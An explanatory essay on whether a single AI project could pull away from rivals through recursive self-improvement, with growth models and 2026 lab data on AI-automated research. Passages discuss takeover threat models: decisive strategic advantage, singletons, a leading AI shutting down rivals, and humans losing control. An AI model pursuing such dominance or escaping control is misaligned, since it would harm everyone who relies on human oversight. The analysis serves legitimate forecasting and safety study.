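# Could One AI Project Pull Away from All Its Rivals? The Argument for a Runaway Lead

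## The argument that one AI project could outrun all the others

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid growth in AI capability, driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. It is local if it happens inside one project while the others stay far behind. One company, laboratory or state programme would use its AI to build better AI, use that AI to build the next version, and soon have systems far more capable than anything its rivals have. Older writing calls this "foom". Many people who take the idea seriously also think the lead could grow large enough for the project, or the AI itself, to dominate the world.

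People disagree about nearly every part of this argument, including whether anything unusual is happening. AI researchers now use AI in their own work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see this as the early stage of a feedback loop, while others think it is about as significant as the move from paper to spreadsheets. Another group accepts the feedback loop but denies that one project could keep the benefits to itself. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, argues that intelligence consists of many separately built parts, so no single project can improve it much faster than the rest of the world does. One can also accept a very large technical lead but doubt that it would translate into power.

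### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows. Writers phrase it differently, and some stop at premise 5.

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Each improvement in AI makes the next improvement come faster.
3. Some project reaches this point before the others.
4. Its rivals do not obtain its improvements in time.
5. The capability gap between the project and its rivals therefore grows.
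6. A large enough gap gives the project dominance.

Premises 1 and 2 describe a self-improvement loop in which AI does AI research, which yields better AI, which does more AI research. The loop could run just as well if thirty laboratories bought, copied and stole each other's best ideas every week. AI would then advance at a startling rate, but no laboratory would pull away from the rest. This distributed intelligence explosion is what happens if premises 1 and 2 hold and premise 4 fails. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is therefore reason to think that progress may become fast, but not yet that one project will pull away. A project could also pull away without an explosion. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that a large gap can open because one project grows faster than the others for long enough.

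Premise 3 assumes very little, since some project has to be first. The sizes of two things matter more: how long the runner-up takes to reach the same point, and how much the leader gains in the meantime. "How far behind" can mean two different things, which an everyday example can help show.

Two cars leave a village on the same road, ten seconds apart. At 30 kilometres an hour, the second car trails by about 83 metres. After both speed up to 120 on a motorway, it trails by about 333 metres, though it still passes every signpost ten seconds after the first. The ten seconds represent the *time lag*, the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. The distance represents the *capability gap*, the leader's advantage at a single moment.

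A constant lag therefore gives a widening gap whenever the pace picks up, and premise 5 doesn't require anybody to stall. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about AI. Recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI's part in building its own successors, would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes, and it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. (How the gap grows depends on the equations one assumes for AI progress, which the next section sets out.)

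This is also why premise 4 contains the words "in time". Improvements leak out of a project through publication, sale, copying, theft and the movement of staff, but these spillovers take time. A method that reaches a rival after six months helps a lot if the field has barely moved, and much less if the leader has since built several generations of systems. So the faster the loop in premise 2 runs, the shorter the period for which the leader has to keep its secrets, and the easier premise 4 is to satisfy. Someone who doubts premise 2 therefore has a reason to doubt premise 4 as well.

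Premise 6 concerns power and needs its own support. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's guide, argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology outweighs the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would be equivalent to ten trillion dollars, which is still only a modest fraction of world output, as Christiano noted in the discussion below the post. He thought such an increase was conceivable but unlikely.

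A commenter objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy if it could overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces of the major countries. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to confiscate a hugely productive firm's assets than to be defeated by it. His answer depends on the world having some warning. He conceded that very fast changes in capability, especially ones that surprised most of the world, could give one actor a decisive lead.

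Katja Grace notes a further gap between capability and power. All the copies of one AI might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity but still not form a single actor, because different owners use them for different ends. A company that sells its AI to everybody could end up in roughly this position.

### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good supported building one, and opened the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".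 His reasoning covers premises 1 and 2, but it concerns machines leaving humanity behind and does not involve competing projects.

Competitors became central to the argument in late 2008, when Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a later in-person debate. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It sells a few minor patents, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to keep improving its tools in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

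Hanson then offered a real case that seemed to come close to UberTool. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team to do this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the project displaced nobody, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should fare better if UberTool sounds implausible.

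The most useful part of the exchange may be Hanson's list of factors that help the best competitor in a field pull further ahead, including "lumpy" design, where quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones, and cumulative advantage, where earlier wins make later wins easier. Leaks of information, shared standards and firms' need for each other's inputs keep competitors closer together. Hanson found history broadly reassuring. Early life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, but the winners in farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else, mainly, he thought, because information leaked much more easily by then.

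Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he used to explain why human brains took over the planet while Engelbart's team did not take over anything. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers. The two largely agreed on which quantities matter but disagreed about how large they would be for AI, and no data existed in 2008 that could settle the disagreement.

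The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the word "takeoff" for the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and sorted takeoffs by how long they last. The duration matters because of the time lag. In the historical examples that Bostrom collected, as Katja Grace summarises them, leading projects had a head start of a few months to a few years. Set against a lag of that size, the takeoff speeds have different consequences:

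| Takeoff | Duration | If the nearest rival is months to a few years behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Minutes to days | The leader finishes before anyone else begins |
| Moderate | Months or years | Takeoffs may overlap, and the outcome is open |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Several projects can take off side by side |

Even if two projects' takeoffs overlap, the one that starts slightly later may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, provided that takeoff accelerates as it goes. Bostrom therefore thought a single winner was a serious possibility even without a fast takeoff.

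The argument depends on the projects staying separate. Bostrom also considered collaboration between countries, and if the leading projects pool their work before the takeoff begins, they have no close rival left to outrun. Such a collaboration may be hard to maintain, though. One participant in the discussion of Katja Grace's guide remarked that a country leaving a shared nuclear project has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, while a country leaving a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives.

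Bostrom's now-standard term *decisive strategic advantage* means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level required depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination probably also requires more than the power to destroy, because a dominant actor may have to be safe from attack by everyone else, including attacks with weapons that do not exist yet.

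A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to solve the major problems of global coordination and to prevent any challenge to itself. It could be a world democracy, a tyranny or an AI. Whoever has the advantage may not create a singleton, because they may decline to use the advantage out of caution or scruple. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely to use it than a group of humans.

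### Why the question is live in 2026

In 2014, premise 1 was a conjecture about a distant technology. Laboratories now report that AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic, for example, says that AI completed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. A later section assesses these self-reported figures.

In September 2026, 22 authors presented this prospect to governments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as people who work for the competing companies. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, mentions OpenAI's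 chief scientist (Jakub Pachocki), Microsoft's chief scientific officer (Eric Horvitz) and a co-founder of Anthropic (Jack Clark).

Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned about an explosion through software alone, because a better AI system can start doing research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at costs like today's, a single leading developer's existing computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They also identify several frictions: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs are hard to speed up. They judge that the feedback loop could overcome these frictions, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

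In one of their calculations, which assumes full automation and no other bottlenecks, progress is ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. If a leader and a follower six months behind both moved at that pace, the gap between them would equal five years of progress at today's rate. An effect that large makes premise 5 worth taking seriously even for a close race.

The authors fear that capabilities will grow faster than society can adapt and that humans will lose control of the systems. They also fear that checks on power will erode, which is close to premise 6. Checks within and between states and companies work, they write, only while "no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and the prospect alone could tempt its rivals to strike first.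 *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary dated 28 September by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), extends this point to modest leads in AI capability generally.

On the question of a runaway lead, though, the paper mostly supports premises 1 and 2 and offers very little on premise 4. Chan and colleagues grant in one sentence that the diffusion of capabilities or technology could help preserve checks on power, but they do not estimate how quickly rivals would catch up. Their policy proposals apply whether or not one project pulls away. They ask governments to gain visibility into automated research inside the companies, develop ways to steer and constrain it, and prepare society before it starts, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

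## How self-improvement turns a head start into a widening gap

How much a constant time lag widens the capability gap depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder. Several writers have modeled this mathematically, but mostly for a single project. Adding a second project to these models shows that a head start becomes a runaway lead only under fairly specific conditions.

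### Work divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a simple relation. A system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the work applied to it, divided by recalcitrance, his word for how much work one further unit of intelligence costs. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, writes this as

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, O is the work put into improving the system, and R is the recalcitrance. While people do the work, O doesn't depend on I, so there is no feedback loop. The loop begins once the system does nearly all the work on itself. Hoffman, following Bostrom, then treats intelligence as a capacity for work, so O becomes proportional to I. The outcome then depends on how R changes as the system improves.

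If R stays constant, intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, which is exponential growth. If R rises in step with I, the extra ability and the extra difficulty cancel, and intelligence rises by the same amount every month. If R falls in proportion to 1/I, the speed of growth is proportional to I², and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. One formula covers all of these cases:

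dI/dt = c · I^α

(Hoffman calls the constant A, but economists use that letter for something else.) The exponent α measures how strongly capability feeds back into the speed of progress, after accounting for any change in difficulty. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−α) times as long as the one before.

- With α below 1, doublings get slower. At α = 1/2, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.
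- With α equal to 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- With α above 1, doublings get faster. At α = 2, each takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, all later doublings fit into the year after it.

No real project can double infinitely often. Some physical limit prevents it, so the equation stops applying before the curve goes vertical.

The argument for α = 2 starts with a fixed team that doubles its system's capacity at regular intervals. The work is constant while the system grows exponentially, so recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. If the system then takes over the team's job, the work grows with I as well, and the two effects multiply to give I². Bostrom mentions Moore's law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles regularly, as a possible example. But chipmakers have put growing resources into development and manufacturing, so the doublings didn't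 come from constant effort. Hoffman concludes that the case for falling recalcitrance is ambiguous.

### Two identical projects, three months apart

Suppose two projects are identical except that one starts three months after the other. The follower receives nothing from the leader, and the leader doesn't interfere with it. The follower's capability therefore always equals the leader's three months earlier. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's. These figures and the variations below are illustrations calculated from Hoffman's equation, not estimates for any real laboratory.

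| α | How the leader grows | Ratio of leader to follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | With the square of elapsed time | 1.78 after 12 months, 1.11 after 60 |
| 1 | Doubles every year | 1.19 throughout |
| 1 | Doubles every month | 8 throughout |
| 2 | Goes vertical at a finite date | 1.25 at 12 months before that date, 4 at one month, 31 at a tenth of a month |

At α = 1/2, if both projects start from almost nothing, a leader with a three-month head start is about 1.8 times as capable as the follower after 12 months (12²/9²). After 60 months the ratio falls to about 1.1 (60²/57²), because three months matter less as both projects get older. At α = 1 the leader stays ahead by the same number of doublings, a quarter of one if capability doubles yearly and three if it doubles monthly. At α = 2 capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve goes vertical, so when the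 leader has one month left and the follower has four, the leader is four times as capable.

The ratio grows only if the more capable project also has the higher percentage growth rate. That rate is c · I^(α−1), which rises with I only when α is above 1. Exponential growth (α = 1) keeps the ratio between two otherwise identical projects constant, even though people often describe a runaway lead as "exponential".

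In the α = 1/2 example, the absolute difference grows even though the ratio falls, from 63 units after 12 months (144 minus 81) to 351 after 60 (3,600 minus 3,249). The leader would seem to be pulling away on an ordinary graph, while the follower would seem to be catching up on a logarithmic one. The difference grows for any α above 0, so a widening difference is weak evidence of a runaway lead.

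An exponent above 1 also doesn't guarantee rapid change. At α = 1.1, each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last. If the first takes a year, the curve goes vertical after about 15 years, compared with two years at α = 2. The ratio between the two projects would be 1.18 at the start, 1.28 after five years and 1.64 after ten, which leaves time for many other events that could change the race.

Even at α = 2, the follower's curve goes vertical three months after the leader's if nobody stops it. The enormous ratios apply only to those three months, so the leader has to use that time to secure a permanent advantage.

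A sudden switch may be closer to what people imagine when one laboratory automates its research first. Suppose capability doubles every year until a project reaches some threshold, and every month after that. The leader crosses the threshold three months before the follower. At that point the leader is 1.19 times as capable as the follower. The ratio climbs to about 2.2 after one month and 4.2 after two, reaches 8 after three, and stays there. If the fast period later ends at some higher capability level, the leader slows down first. The follower keeps doubling monthly for another three months, and the ratio falls back to 1.19.

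In all these cases, each project speeds up when its own capability reaches a given level. The result is different if they all speed up on the same date. If the two cars from the village sped up at the same instant, the distance between them would stay at 83 metres and the time lag would fall to two and a half seconds.

Some of AI's acceleration reaches every developer at once, because computing power grows over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a model of two countries developing AI. If the leader halts, a follower six months behind, with the leader's computing power but no access to its ideas, catches up in only 4.4 months, because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. If the leader keeps going, Gan's assumed growth rates imply that the six-month lag shrinks to about 2.7 months within a year. The numbers are illustrative, but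 they show why the source of an acceleration matters. At α = 1, a speed-up that reaches everyone at once shortens the lag but leaves the capability ratio unchanged.

### The return to research

It is hard to estimate α directly, partly because it depends on the scale one uses. A computer whose speed doubles every year has α = 1 if one counts operations per second and α = 0 if one counts doublings. Economists who study AI progress often use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of innovation, which one can write as

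dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles progress. At lower values, progress less than doubles because the new people partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above 0, the same staff produces smaller percentage gains as efficiency rises.

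Now suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research work. L is then proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β+λ). This is Hoffman's equation with α = 1 − β + λ. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when r = λ/β exceeds 1.

One can read r as the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. In steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 8, r is 1.5. The Moore's law example included the doublings but left out the growing effort behind them. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The next section discusses the estimates.

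How fast the gap grows depends on the difference λ − β as well as on the ratio r, so an r above 1 isn't enough to predict the speed. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and α is 1.1, the case that took 15 years to go vertical. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.2 but lowers α to 1.05, so growth is slower.

Contrary to Good, Cunningham and colleagues argue that even full automation may not lead to an explosion if returns diminish or some input, such as computing power for experiments, becomes a bottleneck. Suppose r is 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency raises effective research effort by only 0.7%. The product, 0.84, is below 1, so the loop slows down even with no human in it.

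The loop can also bring rapid gains that then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would only halve. A leader would then be at most twice as efficient as an otherwise identical follower. The low-level code that runs on the chips has a similar limit, because code that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

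A gap could also widen in some abilities and not in others. The loop depends on AI's skill at improving algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while a shortage of data, for example, holds back the broader abilities. A laboratory might then be far ahead on the tasks that advance its own research but only modestly ahead in other work.

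### Seven days' lead

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the best-known example of a tiny head start with enormous consequences. In its "extremely local" scenario, the leading projects keep most of their research secret, and their AIs differ too much to trade improvements easily. One AI starts improving rapidly because of a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project has. Late in the process its abilities increase sharply, perhaps because it becomes superintelligent or because it learns to predict protein structures well enough to build molecular machines. If the nearest competitor was seven days behind, that gap is now a "technological gulf", and the leading AI can shut down or restrict any rival it chooses.

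Most growth curves would not produce this. If capability doubled every month, a project with a seven-day lead would be about 1.2 times as capable as its follower. If it doubled every day, the leader would be 128 times as capable, and a thousandfold lead would require a doubling every 17 hours. On the α = 2 curve, the leader is only twice as capable as the follower a week before the curve goes vertical, and becomes a thousand times as capable only in the last ten minutes.

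The example needs capability to rise enormously within about a week. A curve with α above 1 can do this close to its vertical stretch, and so can a sudden switch to very short doubling times or one discovery that opens up a powerful technology. Yudkowsky assumes a "large spike in capacity" near the end, and the example's result depends almost entirely on that spike. He also describes a more extreme version, which he says even he doesn't consider plausible, where a trick yields superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds after someone finds it. The runner-up is unlikely to find the trick within the same five seconds, so the first finder wins almost regardless of anything else. This illustrates why the lead becomes overwhelming if the final rise in capability takes little time compared with the runner-up's lag.

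In his "extremely global" scenario, by contrast, nobody can solve 90% of the protein problem before somebody else can solve 88% of it, so relative leads stay small. He also describes a case in which reinvestment yields little because useful gains require exponentially more computing power. If the return on work is its natural logarithm, an AI that puts in 1,000 units gets back about 6.9. Adding those 6.9 units to the original 1,000 raises the next return only to 6.91, so a week's lead would give almost no advantage.

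### Delays and limits

A short sprint also requires improvements to feed back quickly. Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of delay with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its neutrons multiplied by 1.0006 per generation, but their number took two minutes to double because 0.6% of them emerged late. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

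Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a delay of this kind into a model of AI research. It centres on a number that plays much the same role as the multiplication factor in the reactor:

R_AI = χa / σ

The gain a measures how much better AI raises the productivity of later AI research. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that survives evaluation, testing and training to reach the next system. The hardening rate σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. R_AI reduces to r when the values are constant, there is no delay and the research equation above holds.

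A small lead over an otherwise identical rival behaves like one of these improvements, so the model also describes how the gap grows. However much research a laboratory does, a small lead can't grow at a rate faster than ln(R_AI) divided by the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. If R_AI is 2 and the delay is 0.3 years, a leader that is a quarter of a doubling ahead needs at least 3.6 months to get half a doubling ahead. Under those conditions, a seven-day lead could not become a large one within a week. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires improvements that work almost at once, such as an AI rewriting its own software, rather than a training run that lasts months.

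In Burtsev's basic model, progress gets harder without limit as AI nears the frontier of the current research approach. R_AI then drops below 1 and the amplification ends. A new architecture or scientific breakthrough can move the frontier outward and start another episode.

Burtsev also simulates three closed laboratories that share little. The leader's own self-improvement loop is exactly at the threshold of 1.00, the other two are below it, and improvements feed back after 0.30 years. The laboratories "diverge gradually" over successive cycles. The first to reach the model's thresholds for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence does so after 10.4 and 16.5 years. When three individually weaker laboratories share improvements freely, they reach the same thresholds after about 9.8 and 12.6 years, despite a lower research effort.

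All the parameters in these scenarios are illustrative. Burtsev states that direct evidence doesn't yet determine the main ones, and he chose values that would produce contrasting behaviour. The result for closed laboratories is weaker evidence for a runaway head start than it may look, because Burtsev assumes that the leader has a stronger loop. The gap between projects with different growth rates widens even without an intelligence explosion. If one project doubles its capability every 10 months and another every 12, the ratio between them doubles every five years.

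### Does the gap have to grow?

Some people claim much more than any of these models imply. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. On this view, once AI abilities alone set the pace of AI research, progress compounds exponentially and any gap "could only grow over time", so even a small lead would become insurmountable.

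When two projects are identical except for a head start, the absolute difference in their capabilities grows whenever capability feeds back positively at all. The ratio between them stays constant under exponential progress and grows only when progress is faster than exponential (α above 1). The time lag doesn't grow in any of these cases. An AI that does all the research can still face steeply diminishing returns, so full automation doesn't by itself determine whether the gap widens.

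The claim is even less secure when the projects differ. If the leader is eight times as capable as its rival and doubles its capability every 30 days, a rival that has more computing power and doubles its capability every 25 days will catch up in 15 months. Leaks can also help a follower, as a later section discusses. Present-day developers do tend to catch up where they are weak. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that trailing by 10 more points in a category is associated with 4.8 points more improvement afterward. But people still did much of the research during the period studied, so this pattern can't show what would happen after full automation.

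Amadori and colleagues also quote more careful versions of the claim. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the rhetoric of an AI race, says the strong race scenario assumes that a leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of only months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The equations support Aschenbrenner's claim much better, because it requires only that capability rise a great deal within the lag. But it leaves open whether the lead is insurmountable. An unhindered follower still reaches the leader's present level a few months later, so the leader would have to use those months to make its advantage last.

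## How strong the self-improvement loop is today

AI is already speeding up AI research, but the evidence suggests that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Its strength can be expressed as a multiplication factor, like the one in Burtsev's model. If one improvement in AI leads, through better research, to further improvements half as large, the strength is 0.5. At 1, they are as large as the first and the loop sustains itself.

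A weaker loop still speeds up progress, in the long run by a factor of 1/(1 − strength). Suppose that, without help from AI, growing research teams and chip stocks would double the efficiency of AI software every 10 months. A loop of strength 0.1 cuts that to 9 months, 0.2 to 8 months, 0.5 to 5 months, and 0.9 to one month. Most of the acceleration comes as the loop's strength nears the threshold, so we can infer less about the future from modest effects today than we might hope.

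### Estimates of r

If AI did all the research and nothing else ran short, the strength of the loop would equal r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, drew on work by the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated a value of about 1.4 for image recognition, one of the better-documented fields. In a second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted the available evidence and arrived at a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

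That range covers very different futures. The table converts the range into the exponent α from the previous section, assuming that λ, the exponent on research labour, is 0.5. The calculations are illustrative and ignore the physical limits that would eventually stop any of the curves.

| r | α | Each doubling compared with the last | If the first doubling takes a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
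| 0.4 | 0.25 | 68% longer | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 6% shorter | Goes vertical after about 18 months |
| 3.6 | 1.36 | 22% shorter | Goes vertical after about 4.5 months |

Davidson and Houlden guessed that if AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one. Both figures depend on subjective estimates of r and several other quantities.

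The data used to estimate r have three weaknesses. The best records are for image recognition, and language models may behave differently. Research effort is hard to measure, especially in companies that don't publish their staffing or failed experiments. The most serious weakness is that researchers and computing power grew together, whereas in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the number of researchers would grow while the number of chips stayed the same. If software efficiency doubled 1.4 times while both inputs doubled, and each input contributed half, then doubling the researchers alone would have produced only 0.7 doublings.

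### What extra researchers can do with the same chips

Most ideas in AI research have to be tested by training a model or part of one. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would each have very little computing power for experiments. They could still write code, analyse old results and choose better experiments. How much progress this would bring depends on how well labour can replace computing power.

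Economists often describe this with a formula that has constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is research output, C is computing power and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets a ceiling on output. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(C · L), and output grows without limit as labour grows.

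For a worked case, take the numbers in the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions, roughly a thousandfold increase. With the chips held fixed, the formula gives:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
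| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | None |

The same thousandfold increase in labour could double research output or multiply it by 266, depending on the case. Laboratories' experience is much closer to a tenfold increase, where the four cases are hard to tell apart in noisy data. We can therefore infer very little from that experience about the effect of a thousandfold increase.

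Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite results. The two inputs were substitutes in the baseline model. In the second model, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, they were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back progress.

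The strength of the loop depends largely on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can trust results from small models, a fixed stock of chips supports many experiments, and smarter researchers can get more out of each one. If ideas have to be tested at the scale of the latest model, a laboratory can run only a few tests, however many researchers it has. Software progress reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. But this helps less if researchers always need to experiment near the frontier, because the frontier advances as training becomes more efficient.

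OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives a small hint that chips are scarce. *Research acceleration*, a report OpenAI published that September, describes how the company restricted work on its model GPT-6 Astra after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used the free chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. This doesn't reveal the elasticity, but it fits the company's description of computing power as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

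### What the laboratories measure

According to an index by Anthropic, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level. The share was under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If Claude took over 26% of the work without using any human time, and people divided their time among the remaining 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). By this simple estimate, Claude would have to do half of the work to double the pace. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because some of what it leads may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with a 26% share. It is also compatible with a loop strength of just under 0.5, since a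 loop needs a strength of 0.5 to double the pace, so a laboratory could get almost halfway to a self-sustaining loop without seeing a doubling.

Human review has become one of the obstacles to faster self-improvement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world* reports that checking code became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of it. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If writing code took 60% of a project's time and became ten times faster, the whole project would be only about 2.2 times as fast.

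OpenAI uses a different measure. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a system. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

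OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.

| Task | Estimated success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
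| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

These are large gains for seven months, but some of them may come from a change in the tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the update, mentions OpenAI's warning that researchers may now delegate different work. Such a shift could raise the average success rate substantially without any improvement in the AI. At the rates in the table, the average would be 52% if researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring training runs and writing code to run models, but 68% if they learned to send 80% of requests to the monitoring agents.

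Researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the success rates. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October, according to Infobae, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. These figures measure research inputs. Running more agents may produce more discoveries, or more mediocre drafts for people to check. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that needed close review.

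Who supplies the ideas may be a better indicator. Researchers on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a handful of participants, but it concerns how ideas originate, which the other measures mostly don't capture.

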